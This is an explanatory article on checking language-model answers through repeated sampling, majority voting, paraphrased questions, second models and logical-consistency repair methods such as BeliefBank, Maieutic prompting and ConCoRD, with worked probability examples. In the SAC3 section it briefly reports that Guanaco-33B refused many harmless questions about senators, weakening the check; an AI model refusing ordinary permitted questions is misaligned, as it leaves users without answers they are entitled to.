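Reasoning also narrowed the range of answers on MATH-500, where the smaller model gave 522 distinct answers without reasoning and 339 with it. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the answers covered every option in both modes, but reasoning concentrated more of the wrong answers to a question on the same option.

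### Why total accuracy did not suffer

If wrong answers are more alike, voting should become less useful. Total accuracy did not fall, because reasoning also left fewer problems on which similar errors could change the result. Errors can do so only when fewer than half of the samples are right, since a correct majority always wins. Averaged over the ten comparisons, such problems made up 37% of the total without reasoning and 14% with it. For the smaller model, the share fell from 80% to 17% on AIME but only from 47% to 34% on GPQA Diamond.

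Voting removed a similar share of errors with reasoning on or off. With reasoning off, the smaller model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 84.4% with one sample to 89.4% with eight, a 32% reduction in errors. With reasoning on, it rose from 94.8% to 96.4%. That is a smaller gain in percentage points, but the model had fewer errors to correct, and voting removed 31% of them. Averaged over the four set-ups with reasoning and the four without, voting removed a quarter of the errors in each group.

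Althoubi did find a hint of the expected drawback among the problems that remained difficult. When at least one sample was right but fewer than half were, voting picked the right answer 14% of the time for set-ups without reasoning and 10% of the time for those with it. Reasoning models have so few problems of this kind that the difference could be due to chance.

Agreement among samples remained a useful score whether reasoning was on or off. On the four benchmarks other than MATH-500, its AUROC for the smaller model was 0.869 with reasoning off and 0.805 with reasoning on.

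Multiple-choice questions limit how well any such score can predict correctness, because no score can tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Gemma-3-12B, one of the other models, got 38.6% of the GPQA Diamond questions right, when guessing would get 25%. If it answered some questions reliably and guessed at random on the rest, the reliable ones made up 18% of the full set, and more than half of its correct answers were lucky guesses. Even a score that perfectly separated the two groups of questions would then have an AUROC of only about 0.74. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.61, which is about 0.13 below that limit and 0.39 below 1.

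### Problems on which voting lowers accuracy

Taking the majority answer from more samples can steadily raise accuracy averaged over many problems, but not accuracy on a problem where the model's most likely answer is wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a guide to building AI systems, expresses the common view that accuracy under majority voting "improves monotonically with N", the number of samples, which is false for such problems.

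Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured the effect of majority voting on two small models without a reasoning mode, taking 64 samples for each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond. Compared with a single sample, voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

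Both results are possible because voting can raise accuracy on a question by more than it can lower it. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, a large vote is almost never right, so voting lowers accuracy by about 40 percentage points. The loss must be below 50 points, because an answer that loses to another has less than half of the probability. The gain can be nearly 75 points with four options, because the right answer can win with just over 25% of the votes. Bahuguna's largest losses were 47 points for Qwen and 46 for Llama, and the largest gains were 66 for Qwen and 70 for Llama.

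The count of harmed questions also overstates the damage, because it includes very small losses. If a model gets a question right 2% of the time and voting reduces that to zero, the question counts as harmed, even though the model almost always got it wrong without voting.

High agreement among samples did not reliably indicate a correct answer. When at least three-quarters of the samples agreed, the most common answer was right on 52.5% of questions for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Bahuguna tried accepting the most common answer from eight samples if at least three-quarters of them agreed, and using all 64 samples otherwise. For Qwen, this used over a third fewer samples but left accuracy almost unchanged, at 36.8%.

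Althoubi proposes that this failure occurs because reasoning concentrates errors, but that cannot be the whole explanation, since neither of Bahuguna's models is a reasoning model. The results come from small, old models on one difficult benchmark, where Llama barely beat guessing.

### Giving confident samples more weight

Majority voting can be modified to give more weight to samples that show signs of confidence. Althoubi tested seven ways to do this. Six used one sign each, such as the probability of the answer's tokens, the length of the response or the number of words like "maybe". The seventh combined all six. Across eight set-ups and five benchmarks, none of the 280 combinations significantly beat plain majority voting after a correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, five did, fewer than the 14 expected by chance.

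Weighted and plain voting chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted choice was right 56.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues found something similar in 2022. When they weighted each sample by the average probability of its tokens, PaLM-540B scored 74.1% on GSM8K, compared with 74.4% for plain voting, because the model gave its solutions similar probabilities whether they were right or wrong.

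Bahuguna's measurements suggest why the probability of the answer itself is a poor guide to whether it is correct. In samples that disagreed with the majority, Qwen2.5-7B typically gave the letter it wrote at least 780 million times the probability of the next most likely option. The reasoning had probably settled the answer by then, so the letter's probability mostly shows that the model is following its own reasoning. Correct letters had slightly larger margins than wrong ones across different questions, but Bahuguna found no detectable difference among samples for the same question, which are the ones a vote chooses between.

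Weighting also cannot help if no sample contains the right answer. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) finds that this limits every method that selects among existing samples. Further reasoning, a computer program or a second model can supply new answers, but replacing the majority answer with a new one can also introduce a mistake. The paper counts corrections and new mistakes separately because the change in total accuracy shows only the difference between them.

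### What repetition measures

Sampling a model repeatedly with the same question and settings estimates the probability it gives to each answer. More samples make the estimate more precise, but even 15 matching samples do not show that the model always gives that answer. If it gives the answer 82% of the time, all 15 will still match in about one case in 20 (0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.05).

Agreement also depends on the temperature, which has nothing to do with whether an answer is true. Suppose the answer is a single token, and at temperature 1 the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.4. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares both probabilities and rescales them to add up to one, so "yes" rises to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16) ≈ 0.69. At temperature zero, every sample is "yes", although the model and the question have not changed.

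High agreement thus shows that an answer is stable across random samples, but only a test on questions with known answers can show how often stable answers are right. Exposing a stable error requires changing something other than the random draw, such as the model. When Tan and colleagues changed the model, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B had made a self-consistent error.

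They used this difference to improve a probe, a small classifier trained on labelled answers to recognise errors from a model's activations. They gave Llama-3.1-8B's answers to a second model and combined a probe of that model with a probe of Llama. With probes trained on trivia and tested on the science questions, combining them raised the AUROC for self-consistent errors from 0.73 to 0.83.

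## Rewording the question or reordering the options

Voting over repeated samples doesn't correct every error. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), GPT-5 still made two errors on a 77-question law school entrance test. Changing a question's wording or layout, while keeping its right answer the same, tests whether the model's answer depends on either.

*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) sets out the difference mathematically for robots that follow written instructions, and the same reasoning applies to any numerical answer. Suppose that a model's answers to wording k are off by bₖ on average, and vary randomly around that average with variance σ². If we average K samples of the first wording, the expected squared error is

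b₁² + σ²/K

If we instead average one sample from each of K wordings, it is

((b₁ + b₂ + … + b_K)/K)² + σ²/K

Taking more samples reduces only the random part of the error, σ²/K. Using several wordings can also reduce the systematic part, if they bias the answer in different directions.

For example, suppose a bridge is 100 metres long, and a model's average answers to four wordings of the question are 110, 92, 106 and 96. Resampling the first wording gives an estimate near 110 however many samples we take, while averaging across the wordings gives 101. If the model also overstates the length by 20 metres under every wording, the average becomes 121, so averaging removes most of the error from the wording but none of the error from the misconception. Averaging can also give a user a worse answer if their own wording happened to be the most accurate.

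### A paraphrase check step by step

Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Knowing What LLMs DO NOT Know*, developed an early version of this check, which works as follows for open questions:

1. The model paraphrases the question ten times, at temperature 1 so that the paraphrases differ.
2. The model judges whether each paraphrase has the same meaning as the original, and the software discards those that don't.
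3. The model answers the original and each remaining paraphrase at temperature zero, so that differences come from the wording and not from sampling.
4. The model judges whether pairs of answers are the same or contradict each other.
5. The software computes a score from these judgements.

Small wording changes can alter a mathematics problem, so the researchers swapped only the names of the people in it. For multiple-choice questions, they reordered the options.

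In one example, ChatGPT gave different answers to two wordings of the same question about the Indian patriotic song "Kadam Kadam Badhaye Ja". It named Ravi Shankar Sharma when asked who "has written the lyrics" and Pyarelal Santoshi when asked who "is the lyricist". The two answers cannot both be right, and neither is, since Vanshidhar Shukla wrote the lyrics.

If r is the answer to the original question and r₁, …, rₘ are the answers to m rewordings, the score is

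Consistency = (1/m) Σᵢ I(rᵢ, r)

where I(rᵢ, r) is 1 if the two answers are the same and 0 otherwise. Zhao and colleagues also compute the semantic entropy of all the answers, which adds information about the answers that disagree with the original. Suppose four of ten rewordings produce the original answer, for a consistency of 0.4. If the other six all produce the same alternative, the entropy is 0.69, but if they produce six different answers, it is 1.67.

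For models whose probabilities are available, the researchers also measured how unusual the question was, using the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the question's text. This measure averaged 228 for questions Vicuna-13B got wrong and 204 for those it got right. They then trained a classifier on questions with known answers to combine the scores.

### Rewording compared with resampling

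Zhao and colleagues compared their check with sampling ten answers to the unchanged question at temperature 0.7. The table shows how well each method detected wrong answers, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, out of 100. The figures for varied questions leave out the measure of unusualness, which they could not compute for ChatGPT and GPT-4.

| Test set | What varied | ChatGPT, resampled | ChatGPT, varied | GPT-4, resampled | GPT-4, varied |
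|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (science) | Option order | 14.2 | 40.9 | 27.4 | 36.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | Option order | 26.0 | 40.2 | 35.5 | 42.7 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | Names | 52.7 | 56.3 | 22.4 | 36.8 |
| SVAMP (mathematics) | Names | 30.5 | 28.2 | 26.0 | 24.8 |
| FaVIQ (facts) | Wording | 57.1 | 59.7 | 51.3 | 56.3 |
| ComQA (facts) | Wording | 31.8 | 42.9 | 37.3 | 59.0 |

Varying the question did better than resampling on five of the six sets for both models. The same was true for Vicuna-13B, but resampling did better on five of the six for Llama-2-13B. Reordering options or swapping names needs no model, so it cost almost the same as resampling. Paraphrasing doubled the cost, from 4.6 to 9.2 cents per question with GPT-4, so the last two rows do not compare the methods at equal cost. Part of the gain may also come from using the trained classifier with the varied questions, since the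 resampling score was a simple measure of agreement.

Later work confirms that rewording a prompt adds variation beyond that from resampling. *Compared to What?* (2026) measured how often particular changes to medical cases altered a model's yes-or-no answers. In 14 of 24 combinations of change, task and model, the change altered answers more often than resampling the same prompt did. But some of these effects were no larger than those of harmless paraphrasing, so a researcher who compared them only with resampling would wrongly attribute them to the medical change.

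That extra variation helps detect errors only if wrong answers change more than right ones. In *Finding the Cracks*, Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) found this pattern with Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics. Their method creates several versions of a solution by changing one influential word in the model's first attempt. In one example, 3,000 of the spectators at a match are women and children, with five times as many children as women. The model took all 3,000 to be women and answered that there were 15,000 children, but changing one early word led it to the right answer, 2,500. The model completes each version under both the original question and paraphrases of it, and the method picks the answer that matches most often across these wordings. Solutions that led to right answers held up better under paraphrasing than those that led to wrong answers.

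This evidence doesn't show that rewording is the best check available. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, tested 24 ways to score an answer from a model's output alone, on four models and four sets of questions. No method was best in every case. The methods that generally did well compared several candidate answers or combined different kinds of signal, and Wang and Zhang don't single out rewording as one of them.

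### Adding a second model

*SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) combined rewording the question with asking a second model. When asked several times whether 3691 is prime, GPT-3.5 kept wrongly answering that it is not, once claiming that it is "divisible by 7 and 13" and once citing 7 and 19. GPT-3.5 answered correctly when the question was reworded, for example as whether 3691 can only be divided by 1 and itself, and a different model also gave the right answer.

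SAC3 compares whole question-and-answer pairs, because a rewording can reverse the literal answer. "Yes" to "Is 3691 prime?" agrees with "no" to "Does 3691 have a factor other than 1 and itself?" A model judges whether each new pair means the same as the original pair, which counts as 0 if it does and 1 if it doesn't. Averaging these values gives three scores: Z_Q for the original model's answers to reworded questions, Z_M for the second model's answers to the original question, and Z_QM for the second model's answers to the reworded ones. The total is

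Z = Z_Q + λ(Z_M + Z_QM)

where λ sets how much weight the second model gets. A high total suggests that the original answer is wrong.

Zhang and colleagues compared ten rewordings with ten resamples of the same question. On questions about prime numbers, the AUROC was 0.66 with resampling and 0.99 with rewording. On questions about whether a state ever had a senator from a given college, it was 0.56 with resampling and nearly 1 with rewording. However, the right answer was "yes" to every prime question and "no" to every senator question, and the wrong answers in the test were the opposite. A model that answered "yes" to every reworded prime question would have separated right from wrong answers perfectly without knowing anything about primes.

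Results on two sets of open questions are more informative. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts, the AUROC was 0.74 for resampling, 0.81 for rewording and 0.88 when a second model, Guanaco-33B, answered the reworded questions. On questions that people had typed into Google, the figures were 0.71, 0.77 and 0.73, so rewording helped again, but using the second model lost some of the gain. A second model can also weaken the check by failing to answer. On the senator questions, where every answer tested was wrong, rewording alone detected 97.0% of the wrong answers, but the full method detected only 85.6% because Guanaco-33B refused many of the questions.

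Goel, Schwartz and Qi (2025), in *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency*, applied the idea to longer responses. Their system, FINCH-ZK, creates variants of a prompt by rephrasing it, expanding it, asking for step-by-step reasoning or splitting it into smaller questions. It typically collects ten samples, each from a randomly chosen variant and model. As in SelfCheckGPT, a judge model compares every sentence of the original response with every sample, and the sentence's score is an average of the results. In FINCH-ZK, however, only samples that contradict a sentence count fully against it, and samples the system treats as more reliable get more weight.

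Goel and colleagues tested this on 847 questions and responses in which people had marked the errors. They measured the F1 score, which is high when a method flags most of the errors and few correct passages. For whole responses, FINCH-ZK scored 65.1 out of 100, and SelfCheckGPT, which resamples the unchanged prompt, scored 62.0. When Claude 4 Sonnet alone answered the varied prompts, the score was also 62.0. For single sentences, FINCH-ZK scored 49.2, SelfCheckGPT 46.8, and Claude 4 Sonnet alone with varied prompts 48.5. Most of the small improvement on whole responses therefore seems to have come from the other models rather than the rewording.

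FINCH-ZK also rewrites the sentences it flags, then revises the whole response using the other samples. On GPQA Diamond, this raised Claude 4 Sonnet's accuracy from 71.7% to 75.8%, a gain of eight questions, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 68.2% to 76.8%. Without the other models, Claude's accuracy did not change. Detection with ten samples cost 36 times as much as the original answer, but using three samples and fewer calls to the judge reduced this to eight times.

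### Agreement that comes from an option's position

On a multiple-choice question, a model can pick the same letter every time without favoring any particular answer. Suppose it doesn't know the answer and picks option C in all fifty samples. If we shuffle the options and it still picks C every time, the samples again agree perfectly, but on whichever answer is now C.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested for this as part of a larger study of agreement. Participants in a graduate computer science course, 53 in all, took 50 samples per question from models in the GPT-4.1 family on GPQA Diamond and competition mathematics, or 265,000 samples in total. Ding measured how closely agreement tracked correctness with a rank correlation, which is 0 for no relationship and 1 for a perfect one. The correlation was positive in all 12 combinations of model, prompt style and benchmark,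 but ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59.

The most consistent model was not the most accurate. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its samples on 77% of the GPQA results, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini reached that level of agreement on 62% of results, and 36% of those answers were wrong.

For the shuffling test, Ding took 48 GPQA questions, with the right answer under each letter 12 times, and drew 50 samples in the original order and in each of two random orders. After shuffling, the majority answer's accuracy fell from 50% to 29% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 46% to 39% for GPT-4.1. The majority answer had the same content in all three orders for only 35% of GPT-4.1-mini's questions and 56% of GPT-4.1's. Both models chose D only about 15% of the time, whichever answer was there, compared with the 25% expected if they chose each letter equally often.

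Much of the agreement within a single order was therefore agreement on an option's position rather than its content. The fall in accuracy is weaker evidence, because with so few questions the plausible ranges for GPT-4.1-mini overlap (35–65% before shuffling and 19–41% after). A simple preference for certain letters also should not lower accuracy on average, since the right answers were already spread evenly over the letters before shuffling.

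A preference for certain option positions does not explain all agreement on wrong options. Althoubi found that matching errors increased when models' reasoning mode was on. A fixed position preference would affect a model equally with reasoning on or off, so it cannot account for that increase.

### Bad paraphrases and bad judges

A paraphrase that changes the question can make a correct answer look inconsistent. When Zhao and colleagues checked a sample of paraphrases of open questions by hand, 95% of those from ChatGPT and GPT-4 kept the meaning. If the mistakes are independent, a set of ten paraphrases has about a 40% chance of containing at least one that changes the meaning (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). Swapping names kept the meaning 99% of the time, but sometimes confused a person's name with an animal's.

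Some questions can't be meaningfully reworded. *Inv-Entropy* (2025), which presents another paraphrasing method, left out problems that consist only of mathematical notation and questions such as "Which of the following statements is true?", whose meaning lies entirely in the options. Reordering the options still works for the second kind.

Judging whether two answers match is harder than paraphrasing. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4 grouped answers to open questions with 90% precision and Llama-2-13B with 81%. A judge can create false alarms by separating equivalent answers or hide errors by merging different ones. The choice of judge can matter more than the choice of samples. When Goel and colleagues used Llama 4 Scout as the judge, FINCH-ZK's score for whole responses rose from 65.1 to 76.3, while removing the other models lowered the score by three points.

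### Errors that survive every wording

If a model has a misconception that doesn't depend on the wording, it gives the same wrong answer to every paraphrase, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect this. In their survey *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) likewise conclude that consistency checks depend heavily on how diverse the prompts are and have trouble detecting subtle factual errors.

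Models that keep their right answers also tend to keep their wrong ones. Zheng and colleagues gave each of 26 models 20 multiple-choice versions of a question, mixing the model's own earlier answer with changing sets of wrong options. Across the models, the rates of keeping right and wrong answers had a correlation of 0.81 when the prompt contained no worked examples.

Participants in Ding's study wrote their own prompts, so the results show how common such errors can be. On half of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for at least one participant, and on 28% it was confidently wrong for everyone who tried the question. Errors that only some participants saw may have depended on the prompt or on chance. But only two or three participants tried a typical question, and some of the official answers may be wrong.

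Different models can also share an error. Ding gave 46 of the same questions to three Claude models. Of the 14 that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got wrong, they chose the same wrong option on 10. Their general preferences for certain letters would predict about five. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 15 they both missed, also about twice the expected number. For GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7, it was 6 of 12, an excess that could be due to chance.

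Agreement between models was still some evidence of truth. GPT-4.1 chose the same option as a given Claude model on 22 to 29 of the 46 questions, and at most 10 of those shared answers were wrong. So at least 55% of the shared answers were right, compared with about 48% of GPT-4.1's answers overall.

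## Finding and repairing contradictions between logically related answers

A model may give the same wrong answer however often a question is repeated or reworded, but that answer may still conflict with its answer to a different question. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from Macaw, a question-answering model. Macaw's answers were that birds have feet and that a sparrow is a bird, but that a sparrow does not have feet. The first two answers expose the mistake in the third, which repeating or rewording the third question might never have done.

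Logic alone cannot show which of the three answers is wrong, so a method that repairs contradictions needs another way to choose among the answers. Most methods use the model's confidence.

### How often related answers conflict

*Logical Consistency Under Pressure* (2026) introduced ConsistencyBench, a benchmark of 1,904 questions in 493 sets, with the questions in each set logically connected. For example, a model that accepts "if it rains, the match is off" must also accept "if the match is on, it isn't raining". The paper tested eighteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The most consistent was GPT-4.1, which answered 83.0% of single questions correctly but reached only 46.7% set-level consistency. Across the models, the gap between the two figures ranged from 36 to 57 percentage points.

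A large gap between accuracy on single questions and accuracy on whole sets is expected, because one wrong answer makes the whole set count as wrong. With an average of 3.9 questions per set, GPT-4.1 would get every answer right in about 0.83^3.9 ≈ 49% of sets if its errors were independent, which is close to the 46.7% it scored.

How surprising the 46.7% score is depends on the definition of consistency. Some researchers, including Mitchell and colleagues in their definition of "perfect consistency", count a set as consistent only if every answer in it is right. By that standard, 46.7% is roughly what 83% accuracy implies. If a set counts whenever its answers could all be true together, the expected score depends on how tightly the questions constrain one another. For four questions that must all have the same answer, independent errors would leave 0.83⁴ + 0.17⁴ ≈ 48% of sets consistent.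 For three true statements under the rule "A and B require C", the figure would be 1 − 0.83 × 0.83 × 0.17 ≈ 88%. A score of 46.7% would therefore be remarkably low for the three-statement sets but not for the four-question sets.

The same calculation leads to a different conclusion about GPT-5.4-mini's 98.9% accuracy and 60.3% consistency in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*. Each original question in that benchmark has four reformulations. If the model had been equally accurate on all five versions and its errors had been independent, it would have answered about 95% of these groups without a mistake. The reformulations must therefore have been much harder for it than the originals.

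A more direct test is to count how often a model accepts a set of premises in separate conversations and then denies what follows from them. *Entailment Closure Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) did this with 3,200 groups of questions and found failure rates between 17% and 58% for seven models, depending on the length and structure of the argument. Voting over repeated samples and repeating the premises in the prompt reduced GPT-4's rate from 18.7% to 9.1%.

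In *Configuration Perturbation Induces Logical Contradictions Across Related Queries*, related answers contradicted each other about twice as often when the model's configuration changed between questions. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (2026) measured consistency separately from accuracy by using multiple-choice questions on which any option is correct. Size alone did not make models more consistent, but further training on code and mathematics helped.

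### Tests built on "not", "and" and "or"

Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, define consistency with three equations. Let M(p) be 1 if the model accepts the claim p and 0 if it rejects it. The model is consistent if

M(not p) = not M(p)

M(p or q) = M(p) or M(q)

M(p and q) = M(p) and M(q)

These cover all of propositional logic, because "not", "and" and "or" can express every statement in it. The researchers put relevant facts from a database in the prompt, so that ignorance would not explain the failures. Even so, Llama-2-7B accepted the claim that Brazil has artistic gymnastics and the 2012 Summer Olympics included it, but rejected the claim that Brazil has artistic gymnastics on its own.

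A model that says "yes" to everything satisfies the second and third equations, so only negated questions can reveal its inconsistency. According to *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), Ghosh and colleagues found that Llama-2-70B said "yes" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not one.

For simple facts, however, Ghosh and colleagues made false claims by replacing part of a true claim rather than negating it. For example, they asked whether the Golden Globe for best director had honoured *Born on the Fourth of July*, and then whether it had honoured *Chamada a Cobrar*. Llama-2-7B answered "yes" to both. The second answer is wrong, but it doesn't contradict the first, since the award can honour different films in different years. The test therefore needs an answer key to show that the second claim is false.

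Recognising a contradiction among given statements is a different skill from avoiding one. *LogiConBench* (2026) tests recognition by giving models groups of two to five computer-generated statements, each labelled true or false, and having them judge whether the labels contradict one another. Without worked examples, GPT-5 was right 90% of the time for two statements and 87.5% for five.

In a harder task from the same benchmark, models must list every consistent way to label the statements. For the three statements about golden retrievers, the correct list contains seven of the eight combinations. GPT-5 gave a completely correct list 34% of the time, and most of the other 13 models did so less than 1% of the time. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

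### Choosing which answer to change

Most repair methods have three steps. The software first collects answers to related questions, along with the model's confidence in each. It then finds the logical relations between the answers. Finally, it chooses a combination of answers that respects these relations while keeping the total confidence in the answers it overrides as low as possible. This last step is a standard computer science problem called weighted MaxSAT (short for "maximum satisfiability"), which existing programs can solve.

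Suppose a model says "yes" with probability 0.95 to "a peahen is a female bird", 0.95 to "female birds lay eggs" and 0.30 to "a peahen lays eggs". The most likely answers are yes, yes and no, which contradict one another. Majority voting over 15 samples on the last question would reduce the chance of a correct answer from 30% for a single sample to about 5%.

We can repair the answers by treating them as independent and multiplying their probabilities to get the probability of each combination. We then exclude the contradictory combination and rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one.

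| Peahen is a female bird | Female birds lay eggs | Peahen lays eggs | Probability before | Probability after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | 0.632 | forbidden | 0 |
| yes | yes | yes | 0.271 | 0.735 | 0.85 |
| yes | no | no | 0.033 | 0.090 | 2.94 |
| no | yes | no | 0.033 | 0.090 | 2.94 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.014 | 0.039 | 3.79 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.014 | 0.039 | 3.79 |
| no | no | no | 0.002 | 0.005 | 5.89 |
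| no | no | yes | 0.001 | 0.002 | 6.74 |

The seven permitted combinations had a total probability of 0.368. "A peahen lays eggs" is true in four of them, which together had a probability of 0.30, so its probability rises to 0.30/0.368 ≈ 0.81. The other two claims fall from 0.95 to 0.86, because the contradiction is also some evidence against them.

A MaxSAT solver reaches the same decision by comparing costs. If the model gives its preferred answer a probability p, then overriding that answer costs

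w = ln(p / (1 − p))

The weight is 2.94 for each of the first two claims and 0.85 for the third, where the preferred answer is "no" with probability 0.70. The penalty for a combination is the sum of the weights of the answers it overrides. The permitted combination with the lowest penalty changes only the third answer. With these weights, the permitted combination with the lowest penalty is always the most probable one, because overriding an answer with probability p and weight w multiplies the combination's probability by (1 − p)/p, which is e⁻ʷ.

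Repair succeeds here because the model assigned high confidence to the two true claims and low confidence to the third. If it had wrongly answered that a peahen is a male bird, its answer that a peahen does not lay eggs would have been consistent with the others, leaving no contradiction to repair.

### When the rule has exceptions

Suppose the model answers "yes" with probability 0.99 to "a penguin is a bird", 0.90 to "birds can fly" and 0.10 to "penguins can fly". The forbidden combination, "yes" to the first two and "no" to the third, has a probability of 0.99 × 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 0.80. Excluding it leaves 0.198, so the probability that penguins can fly rises from 0.10 to 0.10/0.198 ≈ 0.50. In a MaxSAT solver, accepting that penguins can fly and rejecting "birds can fly" carry the same penalty of 2.20, so the two repairs are tied. If the probability for "birds can fly" were 0.95, the probability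 for "penguins can fly" would rise to 0.65 and the solver would return the wrong answer, that penguins can fly.

The model's original answers were all reasonable. "Birds can fly" is true as a loose generalisation, but the rule applies it to every bird. "Female birds lay eggs" is a generalisation too, and the repair worked because peahens are not an exception to it.

Soft constraints reduce this problem by making a combination that breaks a rule less likely instead of forbidding it. If breaking the rule divides a combination's probability by five, the probability that penguins can fly is 0.28 and the probability that a peahen lays eggs is 0.61, so the more likely answer is right in both cases. But a penalty that suits these two examples may not suit others, and a system has to set it without information about which rules have exceptions.

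Enforcing even a sound rule can spread an error from one answer to another. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.90 to "a whale is a fish", 0.95 to "fish have gills" and 0.30 to "a whale has gills". Ruling out the case where the first two are true and the third is false raises the third probability to 0.75, so the model's misconception about whales turns a right answer into a wrong one.

### BeliefBank: constraints written in advance

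*BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) describes an early repair system built around the language model Macaw. The system stored Macaw's answers to simple claims about 85 animals and plants, such as "a poodle is a dog", and the model's confidence in each. The researchers supplied 2,612 soft constraints drawn from public databases of common knowledge. Some were implications, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail", and others were mutual exclusions, such as "nothing is both a bird and a fish". After each batch of questions, a MaxSAT solver revised the stored answers.

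In one case, Macaw classified a pine as both a plant and a vertebrate. Rejecting "a pine is a plant" would have created new conflicts, for example with "a pine is a tree", so the solver correctly rejected "a pine is a vertebrate".

The share of applicable constraints that the answers obeyed rose from about 72% to about 95%. The F1 score for identifying true claims rose from 69.3 to 85.8 out of 100. Kassner and colleagues also tried reminding Macaw of its relevant earlier answers when they asked a new question. Reminders alone raised the F1 score to 79.5, and combining them with the solver raised it to 86.6. Reminders could also cause errors. For example, the earlier mistake "a poodle is not a mammal" led Macaw to deny that a poodle is a dog.

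Two features of the test favoured the solver. First, Macaw accepted about 98% of the true claims, but only 54% of the claims it accepted were true. It accepted "a poodle is a bathroom", for example. Rules that forbid overlapping categories suit a model that accepts too many claims. Second, the researchers derived much of the answer key from the same constraints that the solver enforced, so a system could lose points for answering correctly about an animal that was an exception to one of them.

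The solver sometimes changed correct answers to wrong ones. Macaw answered that a rat is not a cat, but the solver reversed this because several weak constraints, based on answers such as "rats catch mice" and "rats have tails", supported the opposite answer. Kassner and colleagues used scaled confidences as the penalties for overriding answers, and adding these up can give many weak reasons too much weight. Suppose a solver must override either one answer with a confidence of 0.95 or two with a confidence of 0.60 each. If the penalties are the confidences themselves, it will override the first, since 0.95 is less than 1.20. With the logarithmic weights from the peahen example, it will override the other two, since 0.81 is less than 2.94.

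### Maieutic prompting: constraints from the model's own explanations

The next year, Jung, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Maieutic Prompting*, removed the need to write constraints in advance. They had GPT-3 generate the related statements itself, in a process named after Socrates's method of questioning:

1. The model explains why a claim is true and also why it is false. For "Captain Kirk is part of Star Wars", one explanation for "false" is that he is a character in Star Trek.
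2. The model judges each explanation and its negation. If it accepts one and rejects the other, the explanation is stable.
3. If the model gives both the same verdict, it generates arguments for and against the explanation. The software discards any branch that doesn't lead to a stable statement.
4. A separate natural language inference (NLI) model, which judges whether one sentence entails or contradicts another, finds the relations between the statements.
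5. A MaxSAT solver chooses which statements to accept, including the original claim.

The weight of a stable statement E depends on the model's answers to both E and its negation:

w = (P(E) − P(not E)) / (P(E) + P(not E))

P(E) is the probability that the model outputs "true" for E. If the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to E and 0.1 to its negation, the weight is 0.8. If the negation gets 0.4 instead, the weight falls to 0.38.

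The table compares the method with direct answers and with a majority vote over 20 samples, on three sets of true-or-false questions. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Test set | Direct answer | Majority vote | Maieutic prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Com2Sense (common sense) | 58.1 | 61.4 | 72.5 |
| CSQA 2.0 (common sense) | 54.1 | 60.8 | 69.5 |
| CREAK (facts) | 60.3 | 70.5 | 85.2 |

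Maieutic prompting's gain over voting came largely from the NLI model. When Jung and colleagues replaced that model's judgements with GPT-3's own probabilities, accuracy on Com2Sense fell from 72.5% to 65.6%, which removed more than half of the gain. Generating more text does not explain the gain, because maieutic prompting used at most 18 explanations per claim.

### ConCoRD: constraints between answers to different questions

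Mitchell and colleagues' method, ConCoRD, uses an NLI model to find relations between answers to separate questions. The original model proposes one or more answers to each question, with a probability p for each. The NLI model looks for entailments and contradictions between them, with a confidence r for each. The method then selects one answer per question so as to maximise

Score = ∏ p/(1 − p) × ∏ (1 − r)

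The first product is over the selected answers, and the second is over the relations they violate. Violating a relation with r = 0.8 divides the score by five, as in the penguin example above.

In one of the paper's examples, a model's most likely answer for the capital of both Georgia and Afghanistan is "Tbilisi". The NLI model detects the conflict, and the solver changes the answer for Afghanistan to the next most likely one, "Kabul".

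ConCoRD raised the F1 score of the larger of two Macaw models on the BeliefBank questions from 85.5 to 93.1. The score was 90.5 when ConCoRD used BeliefBank's hand-collected constraints instead of those from the NLI model. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that detecting and filtering relations may work better than strictly following rules set in advance. One possible reason is that a rule collected in advance also applies to exceptions, as in the penguin example.

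Gains were smaller on questions about images, where ConCoRD raised one model's accuracy from 65.6% to 70.6% and another's from 78.4% to 80.4%. The method chose between each model's two most likely answers, and always choosing the better one would have given accuracies of 82.4% and 88.2%.

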